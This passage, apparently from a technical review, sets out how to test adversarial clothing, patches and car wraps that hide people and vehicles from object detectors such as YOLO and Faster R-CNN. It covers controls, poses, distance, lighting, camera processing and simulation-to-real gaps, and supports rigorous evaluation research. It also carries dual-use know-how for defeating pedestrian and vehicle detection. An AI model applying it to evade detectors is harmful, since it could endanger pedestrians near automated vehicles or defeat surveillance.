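The rise from 57 percent in 2019 to 96.09 percent in 2025 doesn't show that patterns improved by that much. The 2019 shirt had a pattern only on its front, while the later clothes also cover the back and legs. The later wearers also mostly turned in place, which is an easier test than walking.

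### Folds, poses and hidden cloth

Of these teams, only Xu and colleagues report separate scores for different poses. They filmed people facing the camera from 1 to 2 meters away while crouching, sitting or running in place. They compared their shirt with one designed without accounting for cloth deformation. The table gives each shirt's ASR on YOLOv2 in percent and the difference in percentage points.

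| Pose | Designed without deformation | Designed with deformation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 27 | 53 | 26 |
| Sitting | 26 | 32 | 6 |
| Running in place | 52 | 63 | 11 |

Allowing for folds in the design helped most when people crouched and least when they sat, probably because a crouching person's shirt is creased but mostly visible, while sitting hides more of it. Designing for folds can't make up for hidden cloth. Xu and colleagues also attribute the low score for sitting to hidden cloth, and they found that both shirts could fail when a hand covered part of the pattern.

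A test in which people only stand and turn will overstate the success rate for places where they sit, such as waiting rooms or buses. The tester can film the same turn with arms hanging, with arms crossed and with a backpack, and report a score for each. Long hair needs a similar check, because it covers much more of the neck and shoulders from behind than from the front.

The evidence conflicts on how realistic the simulated cloth has to be. In the 2023 study, clothes designed on a fixed 3D shape mostly failed on real people. Wang and colleagues also kept the shape of their simulated person and clothes fixed, but they report a high attack success rate in physical tests. They argue that their texture consists of small tiles that each carry part of the effect, so a fold spoils only a few of them. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report testing it directly, for example by filming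 the same garment smooth and then deliberately creased.

Zhou and colleagues have the most detailed cloth simulation of the group. Their virtual person walks at about 1 meter per second in a shirt and trousers whose softness, stiffness and weight vary from run to run. The collar, shoulder seams and waistband stay attached to the body while the rest of the cloth moves, and the hat is rigid. But every run uses the same standard-size man.

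### Control garments

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (August 2026) tested adversarial clothing for thermal cameras against the YOLOv9 detector. Eight volunteers each wore ordinary clothes, clothes with a random pattern and the adversarial clothes at the same position. The comparison is particularly clear because body shape and background were the same for all three garments.

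The table shows these results and the averages from Zhu and colleagues, with ASR in percent. The last column is the ASR for the adversarial clothes minus the ASR for the random pattern.

| Test | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Adversarial clothes | Added by optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal clothing, indoors | 7.1 | 26.5 | 80.1 | 53.6 |
| Thermal clothing, outdoors | 8.4 | 23.0 | 76.9 | 53.8 |
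| Zhu and colleagues, simulation | 0.3 | 6.4 | 99.6 | 93.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues, physical | 14.2 | 14.2 | 71.0 | 56.8 |

In the thermal test, the random pattern raised the ASR by 19 points indoors and 15 outdoors compared with ordinary clothes, presumably because any garment that changes how the body's heat appears makes a person harder to recognize. The raw ASR was 3 points lower outdoors than indoors, but after subtracting the random pattern's ASR, the part due to optimization was the same in both settings.

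In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the raw attack success rate (ASR) fell by 29 percentage points from simulation to reality, but the part due to optimization fell by 36. The detectors almost never missed simulated people in ordinary clothes, but missed real people in ordinary clothes in 14 percent of cases. Distance, nightfall and people standing in front of each other probably caused most of these misses.

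Two of the studies used other camouflage patterns as controls. In the 2023 study's physical test, random camouflage never fooled Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues tested random camouflage in simulation, where its ASR on YOLOv5 was 12.8 percent, and ordinary camouflage clothing in the physical test, where it had almost no effect. The physical result shows that camouflage style alone doesn't hide people from the detector. But because the simulated and physical controls were different patterns, the drop from 12.8 percent to almost nothing doesn't measure a simulation-to-real gap.

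Wang and colleagues also photographed people in different clothes side by side. This gives all the garments the same light and background, but puts each on a different body. If one person changes clothes instead, the body stays the same, but the sun may move between shots. A tester can combine the two methods by filming three people together and having them swap garments until each has worn all three.

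Xu and colleagues printed an older adversarial patch, designed for cardboard, on the same style of white T-shirt as their own design. It succeeded against YOLOv2 in 18 percent of frames, compared with 57 percent for their shirt, which suggests that most of their shirt's success came from the new design. They didn't test a random pattern, and because the older patch was itself optimized, its result is only a rough guide to the effect of an unusual print alone.

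### Choosing the wearers

The wearers in these tests were few and often similar. Hu and colleagues recruited two men and a woman aged 21 to 26. The 2023 study used three actors, aged 25 to 27 and between 175 and 178 centimeters tall, although it had 93 people rate how natural the clothes looked. Zhang and colleagues used two actors, aged 22 to 28 and between 178 and 188 centimeters tall. None of these three studies tested children or older people, whom a car's pedestrian detector also has to find.

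An average over three people can hide a failure on one of them. In the 2023 study, Faster R-CNN detected the wearer in 27 of 192 frames, with 64 frames per actor. The ASR may have been about 86 percent for each actor, but the average would be the same if it was 100 percent for two and only 58 percent for the third. Reporting a score for each wearer would distinguish these cases without extra filming. It would also be more informative than adding frames, because frames from one video are very similar.

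Body shape changes where the pattern sits and how far the cloth stretches. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the texture at random on their simulated person, the detector found the person more often, especially if the design hadn't allowed for such shifts. They consider these position errors unavoidable on real people. In the 2023 study, the patterns designed with deformation still worked on a second virtual person. This is encouraging, but it doesn't replace a physical test on people with clearly different builds.

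Researchers rarely report how they fit a pattern to people of different sizes. If one person's chest measures 100 centimeters and another's 120, the tailor can enlarge the whole pattern by 20 percent or keep its scale and add 20 centimeters of cloth. Enlarging the pattern makes its shapes larger in the photograph, while adding cloth changes which parts of the pattern meet at the seams and works best with a repeating texture. Using the same shirt for both people avoids this choice, but the shirt will be stretched on the larger person or loose on the smaller one. The team should report which method it used.

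The effect of gait is also largely untested, since most wearers only turned on the spot. A long stride or a limp moves trousers and shirt hems differently. Testers can check this by having each person walk the same marked line at two speeds.

None of these papers reports a score for a garment that has been washed or worn for long. Washing can fade the print, roughen the surface, and shrink the cloth, and repeated bending may crease or loosen aluminum film. A tester could film one wearer in the new garment, wash it ten times, and film the same person in it again at the same place. Washing the control garment as well would show whether a change in the score comes from the pattern or from the cloth.

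A team that can recruit only four people should choose them to differ in height, build and sex, and have each wear every garment. Success on all four is better evidence than a slightly higher average from four people of the same size, and failure on one is a limit worth reporting.

Tests on people also need their consent, and often an ethics review. A committee of Tsinghua University's psychology department approved the 2023 study, the study by Hu and colleagues, and the study by Zhang and colleagues. An institutional review board approved the study by Zhu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues mention no review. The consent form should cover publishing recognizable pictures, because these papers usually print frames from the videos and some release demonstration videos. Outdoor filming also records passers-by who have not consented, so a closed-off street or courtyard is easier to use than a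 busy crossing. Wearers should never test the clothes in front of a moving automated vehicle, because its detector would miss them if the attack worked.

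## Varying distance, angle and light

Most of the people in the clothing tests stood 2 to 4 meters from the camera, and camouflage that works at that distance may fail at 20 meters, from behind or at dusk. In a sweep, the tester changes one of these conditions in steps and keeps the others fixed. Distance, angle and light also affect how often the detector misses an ordinary person or car, so the tester needs to run the controls at every step.

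### How many pixels a pattern covers

The surveillance camera in *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of clothing meant to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras, takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and covers 87.6 degrees from left to right. This gives its focal length in pixels:

focal length in pixels = (image width / 2) / tan(field of view / 2) = 960 / tan 43.8° ≈ 1,000

An object of width W at distance d therefore covers about 1,000 × W / d pixels. The table gives results for a pattern element 5 centimeters wide, such as one colored blotch, and for a person 1.75 meters tall. The last two columns apply if software shrinks the picture to 416 pixels wide and keeps its proportions.

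| Distance | Element, original image | Element, after shrinking | Person's height, after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 16.7 pixels | 3.6 pixels | 126 pixels |
| 9 m | 5.6 pixels | 1.2 pixels | 42 pixels |
| 30 m | 1.7 pixels | 0.4 pixels | 13 pixels |

Beyond about 11 meters, the element covers less than one pixel, and its color blends with those of its neighbors. The person is still about 35 pixels tall at that distance, which is large enough for many detectors to detect. A pattern made of small elements can therefore become ineffective well before the person is too far away to detect.

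The result depends on the software as well as the lens. Some programs squeeze the whole picture into a square, which would shrink this camera's images by a factor of 4.6 horizontally but only 2.6 vertically. The data sheet can also be misleading, probably because wide lenses compress the edges of the picture. The camera's 4-millimeter lens and nominal sensor size suggest a focal length of more than 1,300 pixels. It's safer to measure the focal length by photographing a board 1 meter wide from 10 meters away. If the board spans 130 pixels in the middle of the picture, the focal length there is 1,300 pixels.

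### A simulated distance sweep

Wang and colleagues simulated five distances and included a random camouflage as a control at each one. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent for the control, their AdvTiles pattern and the pattern from the 2023 clothing study. The columns headed "minus random" are in percentage points.

| Distance | Random camouflage | AdvTiles | AdvTiles minus random | 2023 pattern | 2023 pattern minus random |
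|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 16.8 | 95.9 | 79.1 | 65.2 | 48.4 |
| 4.5 m | 24.0 | 94.4 | 70.4 | 40.8 | 16.8 |
| 6.0 m | 30.1 | 93.0 | 62.9 | 42.0 | 11.9 |
| 7.5 m | 30.1 | 71.8 | 41.7 | 33.5 | 3.4 |
| 9.0 m | 32.2 | 60.8 | 28.6 | 29.1 | −3.1 |

The raw success rate of AdvTiles falls by 35 points between 3 and 9 meters, but the part due to optimization falls by more than 50 points. At 9 meters, the random camouflage succeeds more than half as often as AdvTiles. At long range the person covers fewer pixels, so the detector makes more mistakes whatever the person is wearing.

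At 9 meters, the 2023 pattern hides its wearer in 29.1 percent of images, but the control, random camouflage, does slightly better. Without the control, that figure would look like evidence that the pattern works. The results for an early chest patch in the same sweep would be even more misleading, because its success rate rises from 1.4 percent at 3 meters to 28.1 percent at 9, which could suggest that it was designed for long range. It does worse than random camouflage at every distance.

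The sweep includes no ordinary clothes, so we can't tell how much of the 32.2 percent comes from the random pattern and how much from the figure's small size. Wang and colleagues also give the distances in meters without the person's size in pixels, so it is hard to predict at what distance the same drop would occur with another camera. Random camouflage succeeded less often in their main simulated test than under any condition in the sweep, so the main test must have contained a mix of views that was easier for the detector.

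### Pedestrians at up to 50 meters

Shrinking a pattern does not accurately simulate how it looks from far away. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, measured this error by printing 54 images and photographing them from 4 to 40 meters on five days. With shrinking alone, the error grew from about 0.11 at short range to 0.16 at long range. They then built a converter that also simulates haze, camera blur and the filters phones apply to improve pictures, and its error stayed near 0.11.

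Their formula for haze mixes the object's color with the color of the sky:

observed color = true color × e^(−βd) + sky color × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here β describes how strongly the air scatters light. Meteorologists usually define visibility V as the distance at which 2 percent of the contrast remains, so the share left at distance d is 0.02^(d/V). A pattern at 40 meters keeps 98 percent of its contrast when visibility is 10 kilometers, and 73 percent in fog with a visibility of 500 meters. Haze should therefore matter little at these distances on a clear day. Yet when Cheng and colleagues removed the three parts of the converter one after another, the haze part made about as much difference as the others. The haze part may have accounted for some other effect that makes colors paler, such as stray light in the lens.

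For the physical test, people held a printed patch of 72 by 50 centimeters while a phone photographed them. Each result is the average of three trials, each with a different person and place. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which YOLOv5 missed the person at each of eight distances.

| Distance | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| 9 m | 0 | 0 | 41 |
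| 15 m | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| 21 m | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| 28 m | 0 | 15 | 97 |
| 38 m | 2 | 1 | 73 |
| 45 m | 29 | 20 | 65 |
| 50 m | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The optimized patch has an average success rate of 76 percent, including a perfect score at 50 meters, where the detector also missed nearly everyone without a patch. Subtracting the misses without a patch lowers the average to 60 percentage points. The choice of distances affects the average just as much. Testing only at 15, 21 and 28 meters would have given 96 percent, and testing only at 5 and 9 meters would have given 40 percent.

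The patch was weaker close up because its designers wanted it to work at all distances, and they found that the large shapes that worked best at long range conflicted with those that worked best nearby. A pattern made with the older method of Xu and colleagues averaged only 22 percent over a similar range. This result shows that distance alone does not protect a detector, contrary to a common assumption. Many earlier patterns failed at long range because their designers had simulated long-range conditions badly.

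The team also made clothes, which hid the wearer from YOLOv5 in an average of 76 percent of photographs taken from the front and back. Ordinary clothes and clothes with random patterns had almost no effect. The 76 percent figure drops to 38 percent if any overlapping "person" box counts as a detection, because YOLOv5 often drew small boxes around humanlike shapes in the pattern.

Later outdoor tests have covered shorter ranges. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the patches became less effective as the camera moved back to 9 meters, with the detector's average precision rising from 60 to 85 percent. *AdvSerial* recorded people walking 5 to 30 meters from a camera mounted 5 meters above the ground. In good light, the detectors reliably found people in ordinary clothes over their usual range, while the adversarial clothes kept the confidence of YOLOv2 and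 YOLOv3 mostly below 0.5. Faster R-CNN and a transformer-based detector still found the wearers fairly reliably at close range. In poor light, the detectors' reliable range for people in ordinary clothes shrank by 2 to 5 meters.

### Azimuth and elevation

Azimuth is the direction around the target, with 0 degrees usually at the front and 180 at the back. Elevation is how far the camera is above the target's horizontal plane:

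elevation = arctan(height difference / horizontal distance)

Some papers combine horizontal and vertical viewing angles into a single measure. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) defines the viewing angle as the angle between the direction a person's body faces and the camera's optical axis. By that definition, a camera 30 degrees to one side and a camera 30 degrees overhead have the same viewing angle, although one captures the side of the person's body and the other captures the top of the head.

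Distance and elevation angle are also easy to mix up. The camera in *AdvSerial* stayed 5 meters above the ground while people walked away, so its downward angle to their feet fell from 45 to about 9.5 degrees. Any change in the score may come from either factor. To separate them, a tester has to lower the camera as the person comes closer. If the person's chest is 1.3 meters above the ground, the camera is 3.7 meters above it at a distance of 30 meters. To keep the same angle at 5 meters, the camera should be only about 60 centimeters above the chest.

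Wang and colleagues tested AdvTiles from six horizontal directions, and it succeeded in more than 95 percent of images from all six. The random camouflage succeeded in 14.1 percent at 45 degrees but in 49.3 percent at 90 degrees, where the person is seen from the side and looks narrower. Optimization therefore accounted for 83 percentage points of AdvTiles' success rate at 45 degrees and 47 at 90. This difference does not appear in the raw AdvTiles scores, so both angles need a control. The tests left out 225 and 315 degrees, two of the four diagonal views.

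Elevation had the opposite pattern. As the camera rose from 5 to 30 degrees, the raw success rate of AdvTiles dropped from 98.8 to 88.9 percent. The random camouflage also dropped, from 24.3 to 16.4 percent, so the gain from optimization hardly changed (74.5 points at 5 degrees and 72.5 at 30). Most of the apparent loss came from the detector getting better at finding people from the higher angle.

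An average over all directions can hide a side on which the camouflage doesn't work at all. Suppose a tester photographs a person from 24 directions, 15 degrees apart, and the pattern succeeds 95 percent of the time from 21 of them and never from the other three. The average is 83 percent, but a detector would find the wearer every time from those three directions. In *AdvSerial*'s physical tests, the patterns worked well against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 from most directions, but success fell to almost zero in a few sectors behind the wearer.

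That weakness didn't appear in the study's simulation, where success from behind stayed at 95 percent or more. The comparison is inexact because the simulated camera moved in an arc over the person at a distance of 10 meters, while the physical camera was 5 meters high and 3 meters away from people. If the 3 meters were measured along the ground, the physical camera's downward angle to the chest was about 51 degrees. A report should therefore give the score for each direction and identify the worst.

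### Cars seen from above

Detectors trained on ordinary photographs often have trouble with plain cars seen from overhead. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (January 2026) compares detectors that accept class names as text. It suggests that the trouble arises because models trained on ground-level pictures learn to recognize objects by features of their sides, such as a car's wheels, which are invisible from directly above.

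Two small detectors trained only on COCO did poorly on *AU-AIR* (2020), a collection of drone pictures of traffic, but improved after further training on drone pictures. Woo and Lee likewise started with a COCO-trained detector and trained it further on more than 25,000 overhead image patches before attacking it.

Di and colleagues ran COCO-trained detectors on 26 overhead drone pictures of their camouflaged Peugeot. They published example detections but no miss rate. YOLOv5 labeled the car "snowboard", YOLOv9 "cell phone" and Faster R-CNN "bottle". They conclude that the camouflage is especially effective from above, because the pictures show mostly the wrapped roof and none of the wheels.

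Their explanation is plausible, but the missing wheels would also make a plain Peugeot harder to recognize, and they have no overhead pictures of one. From above, a plain car is a rounded rectangle with dark glass, which a detector might also confuse with a phone. If a detector had found the plain car in 24 of 26 matching pictures and the camouflaged one in 5, the camouflage would be the likely cause. If it had found the plain car in only 6, the pictures would show a weakness of the detector and almost nothing about the camouflage.

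Taking the clean pictures would have required one short drone flight before the workshop applied the film. Di and colleagues photographed both versions of the car from a rooftop but combined those pictures with the ground-level ones. Scoring the rooftop pictures separately would have given at least a partial answer.

### Changing the light indoors

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) made the most careful comparison of physical and digital changes in light, in an indoor test of patches reported in *Breaking the Illusion*. They placed a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person in front of a webcam, and printed two kinds of patch on ordinary paper. A "global" patch can lie anywhere in the scene and is meant to suppress all detections, while a "local" patch has to overlap the object it hides. They tested the global patches on YOLOv3 and the local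 patches on YOLOv5, the same detectors used to design them.

They then made each change twice, once in the room and once by editing the image. For the global patch, they measured mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over the kinds of object. A lower mAP means a more effective patch.

Geometric changes affected the digital and physical patches similarly. The patch tolerated tilts of up to about 40 degrees around two axes but lost its effect when turned more than 20 degrees around the third, which most likely points toward the camera. Larger patches worked better. The digital patch was stronger throughout, but a simulation could still have predicted which angles would weaken the physical one.

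Large local patches needed an extra check because they can lower detection just by covering the object. Schack and colleagues replaced each one with a patch of random noise and kept a result only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise. They therefore rejected the 16-centimeter patch on the plant and the bottle.

They varied the room light from 4 to 61 lux and fixed the camera's exposure time, so that brighter light could overexpose the picture. The digital patch worked equally well at every brightness. The printed global patch lost its effect once parts of the image became too bright, and mAP returned to its level without a patch.

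Overexposure removes a pattern because a pixel can't exceed its maximum value, usually 255. Suppose a camera's values rise in proportion to the light, and two neighboring inks give 100 and 160. With twice the light they would give 200 and 320, but the camera records 200 and 255. With four times the light, both become 255 and the border between them disappears. Brightening a finished picture doesn't reproduce this unless the edit also cuts off high values at the same point.

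The local patches behaved less consistently. As the light rose from 4 to 61 lux, the detector's confidence in the person fell from 0.625 to 0.009, so the patch seemed to work better. For the tennis racket, confidence rose from 0 at 6 lux to 0.75 at 45 lux. The scores without a patch, 0.704 for the person and 0.915 for the racket, are for normal light only, so part of the change may have occurred without any patch.

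Colored light produced the largest difference between the physical test in the room and its digital imitation. Under a colored lamp, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 0.40 with the printed global patch and 0.14 with the digital one, so the simulated patch was much more effective than the real one. The printed patch failed over a wide range of lamp colors, roughly from blue to magenta, while the digital patch became only slightly less effective, and at different hues.

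Shifting an image's hues digitally does not reproduce the effect of colored light. Under pure blue light, red ink reflects almost nothing and looks as dark as black ink, so a red-and-black pattern disappears. A hue shift instead turns the red into an equally strong blue, so the pattern keeps its contrast.

Schack and colleagues tried to correct for this with a small neural network that chose the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best matched each photograph. They had only 28 pictures and used 23 of them for training. A blue lamp weakens red light while leaving blue unchanged, and none of the four adjustments does that. Scaling the three color channels separately might have come closer. The difference between 0.40 and 0.14 is therefore good evidence against simple color edits, but a better lighting simulation could have a smaller error.

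The test used light levels of 4 to 61 lux, which occur outdoors in the half hour after sunset. Direct sun gives about 100,000 lux, more than 1,600 times the brightest setting, and an overcast sky often gives about 10,000. *AdvSerial* simulated 10,000 to 20,000 lux in one of its tests.

The finding about overexposure still applies to daylight, because overexposure depends on the amount of light relative to the camera's settings. A camera set for the shaded side of a car can easily overexpose the sunny side, which may receive ten times as much light. The exact brightness at which the patch failed applies only to that webcam, paper and exposure time.

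### Evening photographs without a clean run

Di and colleagues took 200 pictures of the camouflaged Peugeot between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6 percent of them, Faster R-CNN in 0.5 percent and SSD in none. All three rates were lower than in daylight. The researchers conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage because the camera no longer captures its fine detail.

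Their table has no evening result for the plain car, but the daytime results suggest another explanation. SSD and Faster R-CNN each missed the plain car in about 14 percent of cases by day, and both missed the camouflaged car less often than that in the evening. Even if dim light had made the camouflage useless, that alone would only have lowered the miss rate to the plain car's level. Something else must have made the evening pictures easier, perhaps a closer camera, a simpler background or softer shadows.

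For YOLOv5, the effect of the camouflage in the evening could be anything up to 7.6 points, depending on how often it missed the plain car in the same light. If it missed the plain car in 6 percent of cases, the effect would be only 1.6 points. Evening light also varies widely. Under a clear sky, it falls from roughly 400 lux at sunset to about 3 lux half an hour later, so an average over the whole period doesn't describe any one condition.

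*AdvSerial* reaches the opposite conclusion using simulated images of pedestrians, in which the attack looked strongest at night and in fog. One of its patterns had a success rate of 41.67 percent on a sunny day and 79.17 percent on a clear night, a rise of 37.5 points. But the detector's miss rate on people without the pattern also rose, from 5.56 to 30.56 percent. Darkness therefore accounts for two thirds of the apparent improvement. The other 12.5 points may be a real gain, although the comparison didn't include a random pattern as a control. Results from simulated pedestrians can't establish what happens to a real car at dusk, but they show how much testing without the pattern can change the conclusion.

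### Exposure, white balance and camera processing

Papers rarely report how a camera produces the saved picture. The camera sets the exposure, adjusts the colors so that white objects look white, removes noise, sharpens edges and compresses the file. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) points out that the hardware processors that do this are proprietary and that users don't know how they behave.

Automatic exposure can respond to the camouflage itself. Suppose a silver car fills half the picture and reflects 60 percent of the light, while the background reflects 20 percent, for an average of 40 percent. If a dark wrap lowers the car's reflectance to 20 percent, the average falls to 20 percent, and a camera that keeps average brightness constant doubles the exposure. The background is then twice as bright as in the pictures of the plain car, and the sky may be overexposed. Similarly, a large orange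 garment may cause automatic white balance to make the entire picture bluer, including the wearer's face.

Dim light adds motion blur because the camera keeps the shutter open longer. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second moves 4.7 centimeters in a thirtieth of a second, which blurs a 5-centimeter element of the texture by almost its own width. A parked car doesn't blur this way, so a dusk test on a parked car can't predict the result for a moving one.

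Camera processing can, in principle, determine whether an attack works. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that fool an image classifier behind one particular camera processor or lens but not the same classifier behind another. The attacks produced the attacker's chosen label more than 90 percent of the time. They were designed to be camera-specific, so ordinary camouflage is probably less sensitive to the choice of camera. When Cheng and colleagues repeated their patch test with two other phones, the average success rates were 68 and 72 percent, compared with 74 percent for the original phone. Those averages cover seven distances and could hide larger differences at any one of them.

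Two pictures of the same scene from the same camera also differ. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed an unchanging indoor scene every 30 seconds with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. On average, 78 percent of the pixels changed from one picture to the next. This figure counts even the smallest change in a pixel, so most of the changes may have been too small to affect a detector. Testers can measure the effect on a detector directly by running it on ten pictures of one unchanged view and comparing its confidence scores.

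To compare garments or wraps fairly, the tester should set the exposure and white balance by hand, using a gray card, and keep those settings for every surface in the same light. Saving the unprocessed sensor data, which most good cameras and many phones allow, also helps because the same software can then convert all the pictures. A second, smaller set of pictures taken with automatic settings is useful too, because real surveillance cameras adjust these settings automatically. The report should name the camera and give the shutter time, sensitivity and white balance for each light condition.

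### A sample grid

A grid lists every combination of conditions that the tester will photograph. The one below is for a person in three outfits: ordinary clothes, a random pattern and the camouflage. The tester measures distances in a straight line from the lens to the chest.

| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outfit | ordinary, random pattern, camouflage | 3 |
| Camera position | level with the chest at 3, 6, 12 and 24 m; 30° above it at 6 and 12 m | 6 |
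| Azimuth | every 30° | 12 |
| Light | direct sun, overcast sky, street lamps at night | 3 |

This makes 3 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 648 photographs, or 216 for each outfit. Each distance is twice the one before it, so the pattern's size in pixels halves at each step. For the raised views, the lens has to be about 4.3 or 7.3 meters above the ground, which is possible with a tall tripod and an upstairs window. Street lamps replace dusk because their light stays the same for hours.

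It's better to photograph a full turn in each of the three outfits before moving the camera than to finish all the views of one outfit before starting the next, because the sun may move between outfits. This requires 18 turns in each kind of light and many changes of clothes, but the changing sun then affects all the outfits about equally.

With one photograph per combination, the grid can show broad trends, such as the effect of distance averaged over 12 directions, but it can't give a reliable rate for any single combination. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* used 20 trials per combination of distance and angle. Taking 20 photographs per combination in this grid would require 12,960 photographs.

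A smaller plan changes one factor at a time from a standard view of the front at 6 meters in overcast light. Adding 5 other camera positions, 11 other directions and 2 other kinds of light makes 19 views, or 57 photographs for the three outfits. But this plan would miss a weakness that appears only in a combination, such as from behind at 24 meters. Published tests can also leave out combinations. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* varied five levels of light, three distances and the angle for 30 types of patch, but collected only 540 frames. If the frames were split equally, each type had 18, barely enough for the 15 combinations of light and distance at a single angle.

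Simulation can help a team choose which viewpoints to photograph. *AdvScene* (2026) reconstructs a real place in 3D and tests one fixed patch there from many controlled viewpoints. A team could use such a reconstruction to find the directions from which a patch works poorly, then photograph those directions more densely outdoors. It could also use the laboratory procedure in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which uses life-sized cardboard figures under controlled light and displays the patches on a digital screen. This makes distances and angles easy to repeat, but a screen emits its own light and stays bright when the room gets darker, so it can't replace a printed patch in tests that vary the lighting.

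The same grid works for a car at longer distances, but the tester can't swap wraps between photographs, so each surface needs its own session. The tester should park the car in the same place, facing the same way, for every session. The sessions should be at the same time of day and within a few weeks of each other, so that the sun is in nearly the same position.

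## How far physical success rates fall below simulated ones

Camouflage usually hides an object from a detector less often in photographs than in simulation. The detector may also find the plain object more or less easily in photographs than in renderings, so subtracting one published success rate from the other doesn't measure that loss. Published gaps range from about 10 percentage points to nearly the whole simulated effect, partly because researchers calculate them differently.

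### Calculating a gap

The tester first works out the effect of the camouflage separately in each setting, using that setting's own clean baseline. An effect counts as positive here if the camouflage worked, whether it lowered AP or raised the miss rate or attack success rate (ASR). Two numbers then describe the gap:

gap in points = simulated effect − physical effect

surviving share = physical effect / simulated effect

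A report needs both the gap in points between the simulated and physical effects and the share of the simulated effect that survives in the physical test. An effect that falls from 80 to 60 points and one that falls from 25 to 5 have the same gap of 20 points, but three quarters of the first effect survives and only a fifth of the second. The share is unreliable when the simulated effect is small, because a change of a point or two in the physical result can double it or reduce it to zero. If both settings include a random pattern, its score can replace the clean score as the baseline, and the gap then covers only the part of the effect due to optimization.

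A simulated score and a physical score can be compared only if they come from the same detector, with the same weights, metric and thresholds. The test on a full-size Audi in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* doesn't meet these conditions. The paper attacks detectors that combine pictures from six cameras into a map of the surroundings seen from above. In simulation, the older pattern CNCA lowered the average precision (AP) of one such detector, BEVFormer-base, by only 5 points, from 0.618 to 0.567. On the real Audi, CNCA had an attack success rate (ASR) of 30.00 percent against the same type of detector. Because AP and ASR are different metrics, the larger number for the real car doesn't show that the pattern worked better outdoors.

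The simulated AP depends on how far the predicted center of the car is from the true one. The physical ASR is the share of cars that the detector finds in normal paint but misses in camouflage, at an IoU of 0.5. The team recorded 150 samples of each version of the car separately, so some of the 30 percent may be misses that the camouflage didn't cause. It also trained the detectors briefly on 500 simulated samples before the simulated test, because the original detectors did badly on rendered images. If it used the original detectors for the photographs, the simulated and physical tests also used different detectors.

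### Five patterns on a 1:12 car

*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* provides the best comparison so far. It tests its own pattern, RAUCA, and four earlier ones (ACTIVE, DTA, FCA and DAS) on the same six detectors, and reports AP@0.5 for both simulated and physical tests. Each pattern is tested on 7,687 rendered images and 576 photographs of a 1:12 scale model Audi. The table gives averages over the six detectors. AP and the surviving share are in percent, and the effects and gap are in percentage points.

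| Pattern | AP, simulated | AP, physical | Simulated effect | Physical effect | Gap | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain car) | 75.1 | 92.4 | – | – | – | – |
| RAUCA | 8.2 | 44.8 | 66.9 | 47.6 | 19.3 | 71 |
| ACTIVE | 22.0 | 49.7 | 53.1 | 42.7 | 10.4 | 80 |
| DTA | 31.0 | 66.7 | 44.1 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 58 |
| FCA | 45.2 | 74.4 | 29.9 | 18.0 | 11.9 | 60 |
| DAS | 68.3 | 90.5 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 28 |

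With RAUCA, AP was 36.6 points higher in the photographs than in simulation. AP for the plain car was also 17.3 points higher, so only the remaining 19.3 points, about half the difference, reflect a loss of the camouflage's effect.

The patterns rank in the same order in both settings, which supports using simulation to choose which ones to print. The size of the differences between them carries over less well. RAUCA's lead over ACTIVE shrank from 13.8 points in simulation to 4.9 on the models. ACTIVE kept a larger share of its effect than any other pattern.

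Part of RAUCA's larger loss may come from the different baselines. In simulation, the clean AP was 75.1, and RAUCA achieved 89 percent of the maximum possible drop. On the models, the clean AP was 92.4, and RAUCA achieved 52 percent of the maximum. By this proportional measure, 58 percent of its effect survived, compared with 71 percent when the drops are measured in points. Both figures are correct but measure different things, so a report should always give the clean baselines next to the gap.

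The average also hides large differences between detectors. The next table shows RAUCA's results for each one, in the same units.

| Detector | Simulated effect | Physical effect | Gap | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 63.8 | 56.5 | 7.3 | 89 |
| YOLOX | 70.0 | 37.2 | 32.8 | 53 |
| Deformable DETR | 71.5 | 48.6 | 22.9 | 68 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 62.8 | 57.9 | 4.9 | 92 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 61.7 | 36.6 | 25.1 | 59 |
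| Faster R-CNN | 71.5 | 48.8 | 22.7 | 68 |

The same prints and photographs produced gaps from 5 to 33 points, depending on the detector. A team that tested only Dynamic R-CNN could have reported almost no loss. RAUCA was designed against YOLOv3, which may explain the small gap for that detector, but the gap was even smaller for Dynamic R-CNN, which was not used in the design.

The ranking is also less stable for individual detectors. On Faster R-CNN, RAUCA and ACTIVE were practically tied on the models, with APs of 47.1 and 47.2 percent, but RAUCA led by 13.3 points in a second simulated test, under weather not used in the design. YOLOv3 and YOLOX had a slightly higher AP on the model with DAS, which covers only part of the car, than on the plain model.

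Li and colleagues tested RAUCA, ACTIVE, DTA and FCA on their 1:24 scale model Audi and concluded that all four performed poorly against Faster R-CNN. The shares of simulated success retained in physical tests, listed in the first table, may therefore not hold for a different print on a different scale model.

### Unmatched views and a missing control

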